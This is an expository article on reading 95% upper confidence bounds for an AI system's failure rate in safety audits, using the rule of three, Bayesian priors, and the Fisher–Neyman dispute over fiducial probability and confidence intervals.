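# Interpreting confidence bounds on an AI system's failure rate in safety audits

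## What does a confidence bound on a failure rate say?

A safety audit of an AI system examines whether the system behaves acceptably in the use its owner plans for it. In many audits, the auditors run the system on a sample of cases, count the failures, and report an upper limit on its failure rate, usually "with 95% confidence". Safety engineers assess protective equipment in much the same way, and doctors use the same arithmetic for complications that they have not yet seen in their own patients. The calculation fits on one line, but statisticians have disagreed since the 1930s about what the 95% means.

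### What the auditors count

A measured failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent language models the same prompts repeatedly and counted as a failure every response that a judge did not label safe and coherent. That definition includes harmful text, gibberish, and anything the judge labelled "unknown". Counting only harmful text in the same responses would give an equal or lower failure rate.

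A failure rate also depends on the unit in which failures are counted. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a customer-support chatbot that answers billing questions. Auditors could count failures per reply or per conversation, and a conversation of ten replies has ten chances to go wrong. Zhao's sample claim specifies the unit, the users and the severity. Under this claim, a given version of the chatbot is acceptable for one billing conversation only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%, a threshold Zhao chose purely for illustration. Each outcome must also be judged, by a procedure that software testers call the oracle. The oracle may be a written rule, a human reviewer or another model, and it can make mistakes.

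The audit aims to estimate the failure rate, θ (theta), which is the long-run share of uses on which the system fails in the defined way. This rate is fixed but unknown, and it depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. Suppose a chatbot always mishandles one type of request and never any other. Then θ is 0.05% if that type makes up one in every 2,000 requests, and zero for a group of customers who never send it.

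θ therefore measures how often the system fails, not how many defects it has. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average about once every 5,000 years. Repairing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

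θ is the failure rate across all the uses the audit is about, not just the cases in the test set. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's publication AI 800-3 similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The system's results on its test cases are already known, and people commission audits because of the uses that nobody tested.

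To infer θ from the sample, auditors need a model of the testing process. The standard model treats each test as an independent trial with the same chance θ of failure, like tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. Zhao lists the conditions that would justify this model: the auditors draw cases independently from one stable operational profile, keep the system's configuration fixed, reset it between cases, and judge every outcome correctly. Broadwater adopts the model as a practical approximation and warns that correlated responses would make the resulting uncertainty estimates too optimistic. The arithmetic assumes the model holds, though a real audit may depart from it.

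### The bound from 3,000 clean cases

If a system passes all 3,000 test cases in an audit, the observed share of failures is zero. But a careful auditor will not report a failure rate of zero, because a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably pass the same test.

How probably follows from the model. The chance of passing one case is 1 − θ. Because the trials are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − θ)^n. For 3,000 cases this gives:

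| Failure rate θ | Failures to expect in 3,000 cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.05% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.0998% | 3.0 | 5% |
| 0.15% | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.2% | 6.0 | 0.25% |

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean result drops to exactly 5%. The auditors find it by solving for θ:

(1 − θ)^3000 = 0.05

1 − θ = 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.999002

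θ = 0.000998, or 0.0998%

An audit summary would round this bound to 0.1%. If θ were higher than 0.0998%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The 5% threshold is a convention. An auditor who wants 99% confidence uses 1% instead and gets a bound of 0.153% from the same clean cases.

For small θ, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and the logarithm of 1 − θ is very close to −θ, so the equation reduces to nθ ≈ 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations to use this rule. They calculated upper limits for published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel, and these ranged from 4 in 1,000 to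 12 in 100 depending on the size of the series. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff do the same for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for n above 30. Below that, the exact equation is safer, and it gives high bounds for very small samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three samples each. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each of those pairs is 63%.

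Auditors can also solve the equation for n to plan a test. To claim a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, they need the smallest n for which 0.999^n is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so they need at least 2,995 clean cases. The audit with 3,000 has five more than it needs, but a single failure would raise its bound to about 0.16%, by the version of the rule that handles any number of failures. A bound of 0.01% takes almost 30,000 clean cases, whereas Zhao's 2.5% takes 119.

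IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control equipment, sorts protective functions into four integrity levels by their average probability of failure on demand. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the range for level 3, the second strictest, as 0.01% up to 0.1%, so a bound of 0.0998% would fall just inside the upper end. The standard also has an annex on how many sampled inputs in a row a piece of software must process correctly to meet a level at a given confidence. According to *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels*, a white paper from the consultancy exida, those sample sizes come from the same coin-tossing model. A chatbot with 3,000 clean cases is not thereby a level 3 device, but the arithmetic has long been used outside AI.

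When a sample contains no failures, the lower confidence limit on the failure rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standard two-sided interval to the probability that a language model produces harmful text, and the lower limit was zero where the sample contained no harmful text. A result of no failures in 3,000 cases is consistent with a θ of either zero or 0.09%.

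### Coverage, priors and credible bounds

The 0.0998% is an upper confidence bound, a number that a fixed rule computes from test results. The rule is to test 3,000 cases, count the failures, and find the failure rate at which a count that low or lower would have a 5% chance. The 95% confidence level is a property of this rule, which yields a value at or above the true failure rate θ in at least 95% of repeated tests.

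The words "at least" are there because the actual percentage depends on θ. This percentage is called the coverage, and it is the probability, for a given θ, that the rule's bound is at or above θ. If θ is 0.05%, coverage is 100%, because the lowest bound the rule can produce is the 0.0998% of a clean audit. If θ is 0.15%, a clean audit occurs 1.1% of the time and produces a bound that is too low, while an audit with one or more failures produces a bound that is high enough, so coverage is 98.9%. Coverage falls to about 95% when θ is just above 0.0998%. It is never below 95% for any θ, so an auditor can state this guarantee without knowing anything about θ.

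Coverage concerns the results that testing might produce while θ stays fixed. Bayesian statistics instead assigns probabilities to values of θ, given the observed result. This requires a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ that the assessor writes down before the test. After the test, the assessor multiplies the prior weight on each value by the probability of the observed result under that value (for a clean audit, the last column of the table), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The new distribution is the posterior. A credible bound is a value below which θ lies with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%.

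With a prior that spreads belief evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 100%, 3,000 cases without a failure give a 95% credible bound of 0.0998%, which equals the confidence bound to three significant figures. The two kinds of bound are not equivalent, though, because the match depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians also regard as neutral, puts more weight near 0 and near 100%, and it gives a bound of 0.064% from the same audit.

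This sensitivity is typical of data with no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reanalyzed a medical example in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The 95% credible bound ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which supposedly uninformative prior they used. They also doubt that these priors are uninformative, because each is symmetric and so puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, a belief no doctor would hold about a contrast agent.

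### Three readings of "95% confident"

The usual wording goes back at least to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which Eypasch and colleagues quote. According to the paper, after n patients without the event, doctors can be "95% confident" that its probability is at most 3/n. For the audit with 3,000 clean cases, this becomes "we are 95% confident that θ is at most 0.1%". People can mean three different things by that sentence.

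On the long-run reading, the 95% means that auditors who apply the rule to many systems will report a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, as long as the model of independent trials holds. It is not a probability about the particular system being audited, because that system's failure rate θ and the bound of 0.0998% are both fixed numbers, and θ is either at or below the bound, or above it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes how frequentist statistics, the school to which confidence bounds belong, expresses uncertainty about a parameter through how estimates vary from sample to sample, while Bayesian statistics expresses it through a posterior distribution for the parameter.

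Most people who are not statisticians probably take the bound to mean that there is a 95% chance that this system fails on no more than 0.1% of uses. The data-only reading adds that the test results alone establish that chance. It is natural to reason that the rule succeeds at least 95 times in 100, this audit is one application of the rule, and nothing distinguishes it from the others, so the chance that it succeeded is at least 95%. People reason this way about lottery tickets and weather forecasts without getting into trouble. Here, though, the calculation treated θ as a fixed number and never introduced a distribution for it, so it is hard to say where a probability for θ could have come from. The equation that produced 0.0998% contains the probability of passing 3,000 tests *if* θ has a certain value, not the probability that θ has that value.

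The prior-based reading also gives a probability about this system's θ, but one that explicitly depends on a prior. An assessor using this reading should say "given what I believed beforehand, and given 3,000 clean cases, I put 95% on θ being at most 0.1%". That statement is true for an assessor who started with the evenly spread prior. Someone with a different prior should state a different probability or bound from the same audit, and the gap can be wide. In the contrast-agent example, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% after 167 clean patients. Winkler and colleagues then tried a prior that drew on experience with the old agent, which caused the reaction in 0.15% of patients. They centred the prior on that figure and gave a 95% chance to the new agent's rate being below 0.75%. With this prior, the credible bound after the same 167 patients was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the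 rule-of-three value.

The confusion arises partly because readers often can't tell from the arithmetic which reading an author has in mind. Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the "maximum risk", which sounds like a ceiling on the true rate. They also call it a good estimate of the worst case compatible with the data, which is closer to what the equation calculates. "Compatible" here means only that, at that rate, there would have been at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

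### What turns on it for a deployment decision

Someone deciding whether to approve a system wants to know about that particular system. If the owner expects a million uses, a θ of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures, and the decision may well depend on how likely the true number is to be higher. The data-only and prior-based readings both give a figure for that. The long-run reading gives a figure for the reliability of the auditors' procedure, which is valuable to a regulator setting one rule for an industry but less obviously useful to someone deciding about a single system.

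An invented case shows how much a 95% confidence level can differ from the probability that an approved system meets the regulator's limit of 0.1%. Suppose 1,000 systems go through the 3,000-case audit. Fifty have a θ of 0.01%, and the other 950 have a θ of 0.15%, which is above the limit. The rule gives a bound at or above the true rate in about 989 of the 1,000 audits, which is more than 95%. However, approval follows only from a clean audit, and about 37 of the good systems and 10 or 11 of the others pass without a failure. The bound is therefore wrong in 22% of clean audits, and the probability that an approved system meets the limit is 78%. An official who took "95% confident" to mean that probability would overstate it. If there were 500 systems of each kind, the probability after the same clean audit, with the same bound, would be 98.5%.

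How a bound is read also affects how people may use it. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them became the first child to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, following about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, which looks like the cautious choice, gave a 1.8% chance. Using their posterior average of 1 in 14,000 gave 5.3%. Assuming a pessimistic false-positive rate therefore made the disease seem less likely. They conclude that the entire posterior serves a decision-maker better than a single upper limit.

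Comparing a bound with a measured rate misleads in a similar way. The 1.8% bound for the new contrast agent makes it look twelve times as dangerous as the old one, for which doctors had measured a rate of 0.15%, even though nobody had reacted to the new agent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the rule of three to compare options may reach incoherent assessments, and that the pessimism compounds when they combine several such bounds. An AI company risks the same error when it chooses between an established model with a long record and a new one with a short test that found no failures.

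With the 1,000 systems, the official could in principle correct the 95% to 78% because the mix of good and bad systems was known. The auditor of a new AI system rarely has such information. There may be no comparable systems to count, and two experts asked for a prior may give answers that differ by a factor of ten. The data-only reading is appealing here because it would give the decision-maker a probability about this very system without requiring anyone to defend a prior. In 1930 the British statistician Ronald Fisher argued that such a probability exists for at least some problems.

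## How did Fisher derive a probability for an unknown quantity without a prior?

In the 1920s, the one established method for finding the probability that an unknown quantity lay in some range was inverse probability, now called Bayesian inference. It needed a prior, and people who had no grounds for one usually treated all values of the unknown as equally probable. Ronald Fisher learned this method at school but later rejected it. He proposed the fiducial argument as a replacement while working at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. In his papers, θ stands for whatever unknown number the data concern, so below it isn't always a failure rate.

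### The quarrel over priors

Part of the dispute was personal, and that part began with Fisher's 1915 paper, *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient*. A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities, such as the heights of fathers and sons, rise and fall together. The correlation in a small sample can be far from the correlation in the whole population, and Fisher worked out exactly how often the two differ by any given amount.

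Karl Pearson's journal had published the paper, and in 1917 he and four colleagues replied with a "cooperative study" of the same problem. Zabell (1992) recounts in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that they wrongly accused Fisher of assuming that all correlations were equally likely beforehand, and that they examined what followed from a bell-shaped prior instead. With their prior, which peaked at 0.460, a sample correlation of 0.600 became an estimate of 0.462, so the data had moved the answer by 0.002. Fisher protested in 1921 that such a result "depends almost wholly upon the preconceived opinions of the computer", meaning the person who did the sums.

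A defender of inverse probability could reply that only the prior was bad, so Fisher (1930) made a more general objection in *Inverse Probability*. He objected to people assuming that every value is equally probable because they do not know how common each value is. He accepted the method when the assessor knows that the population was drawn at random from a larger collection with a known mix of values, like the 1,000 audited systems in the earlier example, because the posterior then follows by ordinary probability.

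But this assumption depends on how they choose to express the unknown. Fisher pointed out that the times in which men run 100 yards and the speeds at which they run have different distributions. Suppose an assessor knows only that a man takes between 10 and 20 seconds. Spreading belief evenly over the times gives a 50% chance that he takes less than 15 seconds. Spreading it evenly over the speeds, from 5 to 10 yards a second, gives a 67% chance of the same event, and the assessor has no reason to prefer either answer.

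Fisher's usual alternative was likelihood, which ranks the possible values of θ by how probable each would have made the data. Likelihoods are not probabilities, and we cannot add them up over a range. He wrote that from a sample we can state the relative likelihood that an unknown correlation is 0.6, but not the probability that it lies between 0.595 and 0.605. He added that in certain cases we can also state a probability.

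### The argument of 1930, step by step

The example in Fisher's 1930 paper needs a table, but Zabell reports an easier one from Fisher's 1934 letter to Harold Jeffreys, a leading advocate of inverse probability. A traveller parachutes to a random spot in a circular city, finds that he is 1 kilometre from the centre, and wants to infer the city's size.

The argument starts with a statistic T, a number calculated from the data that can vary continuously. Here T is the distance from the centre and θ is the radius of the city. The distribution function F(T,θ) gives the probability of landing closer to the centre than T when the radius is θ. Because all spots are equally likely, this is the area of the small circle divided by the area of the city:

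F(T,θ) = T²/θ²

The next step is to evaluate F at the distance where a traveller actually lands, which gives a random quantity, E. In a city of any size, E is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.05 in 5% of landings and below 0.5 in half of them. This makes E a pivot, a function of the data and the parameter whose distribution is the same whatever the parameter's value. Any continuous statistic T gives a pivot in this way, because F converts T to its percentile, and 5% of results always fall in the lowest 5%.

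Fisher then turned the inequality round. In 95% of landings T²/θ² is at least 0.05, and simple algebra gives an equivalent statement about θ:

T²/θ² ≥ 0.05

θ ≤ T/√0.05 = 4.47 T

Travellers who multiply their distance from the centre by 4.47 will therefore get at least the true radius in 95% of landings, whatever the city's size. For the traveller at 1 kilometre, the upper limit is 4.47 kilometres. The calculation uses no prior. It gives an upper confidence bound like the audit's, but with coverage of exactly 95% for every θ.

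The last step repeats the calculation for every percentage. The traveller at 1 kilometre gets a probability of 1/R² that the radius exceeds R kilometres, for any R above 1. Together these statements make up a complete distribution for the radius, which Fisher called the fiducial distribution. For a general problem in which F falls as θ rises, the fiducial probability that the parameter is at most θ is 1 − F(t,θ), where t is the observed value of T. The corresponding density is

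−∂F/∂θ

which for the traveller is 2/θ³. Differentiating the same F with respect to T gives the ordinary density of landing distances in a city of known size. In his letter Fisher used the fiducial distribution like any other, and worked out a median radius of 1.41 kilometres and a mean of 2 kilometres.

### Four pairs and a correlation of 0.99

For the published example Fisher went back to the subject of his quarrel with Pearson. A sample of four pairs of measurements has a correlation r of 0.99, and the question is what this says about ρ (rho), the correlation in the population. His colleague F. E. Allan had used the formula from 1915 to calculate, for many values of ρ, the value that r stays below in 95% of samples. A few rows of her table, rounded, are enough to follow the argument:

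| Population correlation ρ | Value that r stays below in 95% of samples of four pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 |
| 0.462 | 0.9693 |
| 0.762 | 0.9898 |
| 0.800 | 0.9918 |
| 0.905 | 0.9964 |

The row for zero is easy to check. With four pairs from a normal population with no correlation, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so 95% of samples give an r below 0.9.

Fisher read the table from right to left, going from an observed r to a value of ρ instead of from a known ρ to r. An r of 0.99 lies about a tenth of the way from 0.9898 to 0.9918, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.765. He called this the "fiducial 5 per cent." value of ρ. If the true ρ were lower than 0.765, r would have exceeded its 95% value, which happens once in 20 samples. Limits for other percentages fill in the rest of the fiducial distribution, which puts 5% of the probability below 0.765 and 95% above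 it.

The limit also shows how little four pairs can establish. A sample correlation of 0.9, which looks strong, gives a limit of zero.

Fisher mentioned that the American statistician Mordecai Ezekiel had sent him graphs of such limits for a wide range of cases. *Fisher's “Inverse Probability” of 1930* (Aldrich, 2000) emphasizes Ezekiel's contribution to Fisher's paper.

### The disputed step

The dispute is over one step in the argument, not the algebra. Dawid (2020) isolates that step in *Fiducial inference then and now* by writing R for the sample correlation, Φ for the population correlation, and E = F(R;Φ) for the pivot. By the definition of F, E is uniform between 0 and 1 before anyone sees the data, whatever the value of Φ. Dawid writes this as E ⫫ Φ, meaning that E is independent of Φ.

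The sample then gives R = 0.99. Fisher still treats E as uniform, which amounts to assuming that the pivot is independent of the data (E ⫫ R). With R fixed, E depends only on Φ, so any randomness in E must come from Φ. E is at most 0.95 exactly when Φ is at least 0.765. If E still has a 95% chance of being at most 0.95, Φ has a 95% chance of being at least 0.765, which is a statement about one population and no longer about how samples vary.

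This second independence does not follow from the mathematics, and it can fail in the parachute example. Suppose the traveller knows that no city in the country has a radius above 4 kilometres. Before he lands, E is uniform for each of these cities. Once he has landed 1 kilometre from the centre, however, E = 1/θ² must be at least 1/16, and if he had landed at 3 kilometres it would have to be at least 9/16. So E is independent of the city's size but not of the distance he observes. Yet the fiducial distribution after landing at 1 kilometre still gives a 1 in 16 chance that the radius exceeds 4 kilometres, which he knows is impossible.

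A traveller with no such knowledge runs into no contradiction, but the step is still invalid. Among landings at exactly 1 kilometre, the share in which E falls below 0.05 depends on how common cities of each size are. A prior describes this, and Fisher had left it out. *Can’t Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher*, a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, calls the step a "fallacy of probabilistic instantiation", which means putting the observed number into a true probability statement about a random quantity and keeping the probability.

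### What the 5% referred to in 1930

It is less clear that Fisher made this mistake in 1930. He observed that ρ can be below 0.765 only if r has exceeded its 95% point, which happens once in 20 trials. He then wrote that "in this sense" ρ has a probability of 1 in 20 of being less than 0.765, so the probability he described is a frequency over repeated samples.

He made this explicit by comparing the fiducial 5% with a posterior probability. He wrote that one could find a prior for which the posterior probability of a ρ below 0.765, given an r of 0.99, is 10%. That 10% is how often ρ is below 0.765 when someone repeatedly picks a population at random, draws four pairs from it, and discards every sample whose correlation is not exactly 0.99. The fiducial 5% is how often the true ρ is below the limit for its own sample when someone draws many samples of four pairs, from the same population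 or different ones, keeps every sample, and calculates a new limit from each.

Fisher saw no contradiction, and there is none as long as each figure is applied only to its own collection of samples. But the example counts against any stronger claim. In Dawid's terms, E exceeds 0.95 in 5% of all samples but in 10% of the samples with r equal to 0.99, so the pivot in Fisher's example is not independent of the data.

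On this reading, the 5% describes coverage, as does an audit's "95% confident" when interpreted as a long-run frequency. Zabell considers Fisher's original argument "virtually indistinguishable" from the theory of confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman published a few years later.

Fisher's wording implied more than coverage, though. In the same paper, he calls the result "a definite probability statement about the unknown parameter" and describes probability as a measure of rational belief. Zabell explains the tension by citing Fisher's view that a frequency in a class applies to each typical member of it. Much later, in a letter to the statistician David Finney, Fisher compared the fiducial case to a die, where the frequency across all future throws gives the probability for any one of them.

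The comparison with a die works for a throw that has not happened yet, but the traveller has already landed and knows that he is 1 kilometre from the centre. The comparison does not settle whether that knowledge should change the 95%, which is the disputed step.

### Fisher's conditions

Fisher never claimed that every pivot gives a fiducial distribution. His reasons are easiest to see in the problem where the idea started. According to Zabell, the biologist E. J. Maskell remarked at Rothamsted in the 1920s that tables of Student's t could give limits for an average at any chosen level. For n measurements from a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution with unknown mean μ,

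t = (x̄ − μ)√n / s

where x̄ is the average of the sample and s is its standard deviation. The distribution of t depends only on n, so t is a pivot. Fisher applied it to Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized in each pair. The average difference in height was 20.93, and the 95% limits came out at 0.03 and 41.83.

But t is not the only pivot for this problem. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935), Fisher considered replacing s with an estimate of spread that uses the sizes of the deviations instead of their squares. The new ratio is also a pivot, and its limits are correct at the stated rate, but it gives a different distribution for μ. This is untidy at worst for a theory of long-run success rates, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants *the* probability that μ lies below 10, because the same data give two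 answers.

Fisher responded by accepting only sufficient statistics, which contain all the information in the sample about the parameter. In the normal problem, x̄ and s together are sufficient, while the alternative estimate of spread discards information. In the parachute example, suppose a second traveller lands 2 kilometres from the centre of the same city. Someone who uses only the first landing gets a 75% fiducial probability that the city's radius is below 2 kilometres, although the second landing has ruled that out. The sufficient statistic here is the larger of the two distances. Once it is known to be 2 kilometres, the other traveller is equally likely to be anywhere within 2 kilometres of the centre, whatever the size of the city, so the shorter distance adds no information about the radius. The larger distance gives a 95% upper limit of 4.23 kilometres for the radius.

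Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, stated the general principle: "All statisticians know that data are falsified if only a selected part is used." He complained that Neyman had ignored this principle in his version of the argument, which therefore allowed many mutually inconsistent statements. Fisher had hardly made the point clear in his own 1930 paper, where he mentioned only that T should be the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ with the highest likelihood. He later admitted that he should have stressed the need to use all the information.

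He also required the statistic to be continuous, which a count of failures is not, and he accepted that counts give only an inequality.

In the 1930s, Fisher thought the fiducial argument remained valid even when someone knew the prior, because fiducial and posterior probabilities meant different things. In 1956 he wrote that it was essential for the assessor to know nothing about the parameter beforehand, and that he had failed to see this in 1930. This condition deals with the country of small cities, since a traveller who knows the 4-kilometre maximum may no longer use the argument.

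It does not show that the argument works for a traveller who knows nothing. Dawid finds Fisher's conditions vaguely stated. Besides the absence of prior information, he lists the condition that the data should be uninformative about the pivot, which is the same assumption, E ⫫ R. Stating this assumption as a condition is more candid than making it silently, but an assessor still needs some way to check that it holds.

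### From all samples to the one in hand

In his 1935 paper on the fiducial argument, Fisher wanted the probability to have both meanings. He said that the argument gives the probability distribution of μ "in the light of the sample observed", and in the next paragraph that this distribution "is true of the aggregate of all samples without selection". For a single limit on a single mean, the two descriptions give the same number, so a reader could overlook the difference.

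The difference shows up when someone calculates with the distribution. Suppose one measurement x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The fiducial distribution for μ is then a bell curve centred on x, and ordinary probability theory would turn it into a distribution for μ². If the true μ is zero, μ² is also zero, but the 5% point of the distribution for μ² is always above zero. The true value therefore lies below the 5% point in every trial, instead of in 5% of them. The original limits for μ hold at their stated rate in the long run, but limits calculated from the fiducial distribution for even a simple function of μ may not.

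Fisher used these distributions in calculations. In 1935, for example, he applied them to the difference between the means of two normal populations whose spreads are unknown and may differ. He wrote the first mean as x̄ + st and the second as x̄′ + s′t′, where s and s′ now stand for the estimated standard errors of the two averages. The error in the observed difference is s′t′ − st. To find its distribution, he held s and s′ at their observed values and let t and t′ vary, although s and s′ would also vary in repeated sampling.

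In 1936 the English statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out that the resulting tests did not have their stated error rates under repeated sampling from the same two populations, so they failed by Fisher's 1930 standard. Zabell describes how Fisher kept changing his reply. In 1937 Fisher objected that Bartlett had treated the parameters as fixed, although Fisher's own original argument had done the same. By 1939 he rejected repeated sampling as the standard. He wrote that the problem was "what inferences are legitimate from a unique pair of samples", and that samples outside the data could not affect the answer.

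Only six years earlier, Fisher had said that fiducial probability refers to the population of all possible random samples. His later position appeals to anyone who must decide on a single audit, but he needed a new reason to attach the 5% to that one sample. His only justification for the figure had been its frequency over other samples, which he now called irrelevant.

Fisher seems to have known that his argument needed an assumption beyond the known behaviour of samples. In 1941 he conceded that Jeffreys might be right that the reasoning behind Student's t was novel enough to need a new postulate. He made no such concession to Neyman's side. In 1945 he dismissed the requirement that a test's stated level match its error rate in repeated samples from one population as an "intrusive axiom".

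The same year he offered his simplest illustration of the fiducial argument. It uses two observations from a continuous distribution with an unknown median. Each has a 50% chance of being above the median, so there is a 25% chance that both are. Fisher held that if the observations turn out to be 3 and 7, the probability is 25% that the median is below 3. He wrote that only people willing to reject "this simple argument" could deny that such probabilities exist. Zabell calls this "a complete admission of failure", which is harsh but hard to dispute. Everyone agreed about the 25% before the observations. Critics had asked why it should still hold once the values were known, and Fisher restated the step without giving a reason for it.

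Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, repeats a common description of Fisher's version of fiducial inference as more a collection of examples than a theory. He also quotes Fisher's biographer, Joan Box, who wrote that Fisher remained dissatisfied with his further solutions until he died. Fisher made one more attempt in 1956, using what he called recognizable subsets. In 1955 he had accused Neyman of rejecting elementary logic by refusing to put observed numbers into a proven formula. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied that probability statements usually stop being valid when observed values replace the random variables in them.

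## Why did Neyman refuse to attach the probability to the computed limits?

Jerzy Neyman at first admired the fiducial argument. In June 1934 he read a paper to the Royal Statistical Society, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), which mostly dealt with whether social surveys should sample at random or use hand-picked groups that look typical. He also proposed what he called confidence intervals, to show how far a sample figure may lie from the true one. Three years later he argued that one cannot attach the 95% probability to limits that have already been computed.

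### From praise to a quarrel

In 1934 Neyman credited Fisher with showing how to estimate an unknown quantity without knowing any prior. He wrote that readers had misunderstood Fisher, largely because Fisher's explanations were so brief, and he offered a different description of the same theory. In Neyman's version, a surveyor works out a range from the sample, called a confidence interval, and states that the true value lies inside it. His definition uses the probability of "an error in a statement of this sort", so from the start the probability applied to making such statements. He called the result "not less than a revolution in the theory of statistics". Error Statistics quotes the statistician David Cox, who describes confidence intervals as an attempt to clarify Fisher's idea, as Neyman did at the time.

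Neyman and Fisher already disagreed about how much the choice of statistic matters. Neyman thought it was mainly a practical question, because a poor statistic makes the interval wider than necessary but leaves the statements correct at the promised rate. Fisher thought it was a question of logic. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 cases but follows a rule that uses only the first 1,500, and none of those fail. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, with coverage of at least 95%. If ten of the other 1,500 cases failed, nobody who had seen those failures would stand by the 0.2% bound, but the rule's coverage would be unchanged.

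Fisher spoke in the discussion after Neyman's paper, and Zabell reproduces his remarks. He praised the "perfect clarity" of the argument and called the generalization "a wide and very handsome one", but said that Neyman had built it "at considerable expense". Fisher objected that Neyman allowed statistics that waste information and applied the method to counts, where only an inequality holds. He also objected that nobody had shown that separate statements about several unknowns in a problem fit together into one distribution. Fisher conceded that limits from a wasteful statistic were true, provided people understood that they were less than the whole truth.

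Arthur Bowley, an authority on surveys whose work Neyman had praised, voiced doubts about confidence intervals when he proposed the vote of thanks. According to *The Second Controversy*, a history on Statistics Canada's website, others seem to have accepted the intervals largely on trust, because Neyman was certainly right on two other points.

Neyman and Fisher fell out in 1935, after Fisher sharply criticized another of Neyman's papers in public. Mayo (2018), in *Neyman's Performance and Fisher's Fiducial Probability*, reprints Neyman's recollection of what followed. Fisher came to Neyman's office and told him that anyone lecturing at University College should use Fisher's textbook. When Neyman refused, Fisher promised to oppose him "in all my capacities" and banged the door.

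### Constants and random variables

Neyman (1937) set out his full theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. It starts by defining a probability as the share of objects in a specified set that have a certain property, so a question about a probability has no answer until someone specifies the set.

Neyman's favourite illustration was the thousandth decimal of π. When he returned to it in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952), he wrote that mathematicians knew only 707 decimals, so he could not say whether the thousandth was a 5. But the set of digits that fit the description "the thousandth decimal of π" has only one member, so the probability of a 5, meaning the share of members that equal 5, is either zero or one. (The digit is a 9, so the probability is zero.) If someone instead draws a decimal of π at random, the set has many members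 and the probability of a 5 can be one in ten.

Neyman gave the example of the average income of people living in London in 1935, which either lay between £100 and £300 or did not, however hard it might be to find out. The failure rate θ of an audited system is also a fixed but unknown number, so by Neyman's definition the probability that it is at most 0.1% is one if that is true and zero otherwise.

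Neyman allowed for other definitions of probability. He compared theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, each sound on its own axioms, and accepted that in Jeffreys's theory earlier economic knowledge could give the Londoners' income a probability between zero and one. His own theory could also use Bayes' theorem, but only when the unknown quantity varied at random and the statistician knew its distribution. He thought both conditions were rare.

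What can vary at random is the sample, and therefore any limit that a statistician will compute from it. Write X for the number of failures that the auditors are going to count and U(X) for the upper bound that their rule will give. Before the test, this statement is true:

P(θ ≤ U(X)) ≥ 0.95, whatever the value of θ

Here θ stays fixed while U(X) moves from one possible test to another. After a clean test U(X) has become 0.0998%, and nothing in the statement can vary any more:

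P(θ ≤ 0.0998%) = 1 or 0

Neyman considered demanding that the probability of θ lying between the limits be, say, 0.99 *given* the observed sample, as people brought up on Bayes' theorem would expect. He dropped the demand because it contradicts the assumption that θ is a constant.

Neyman also showed how to find rules that satisfy the statement about future samples. For each possible value of θ, the statistician chooses a range of results that has at least the required probability if that value is true. In the audit, the range leaves out the lowest failure counts as long as their combined probability is below 5%. A clean result falls outside the range for a θ of 0.15%, where its probability is 1.1%, but inside the range for a θ of 0.05%, where its probability is 22%. After the test, the auditor collects every value of θ whose range contains the observed count. For a clean audit, these are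 the values up to 0.0998%.

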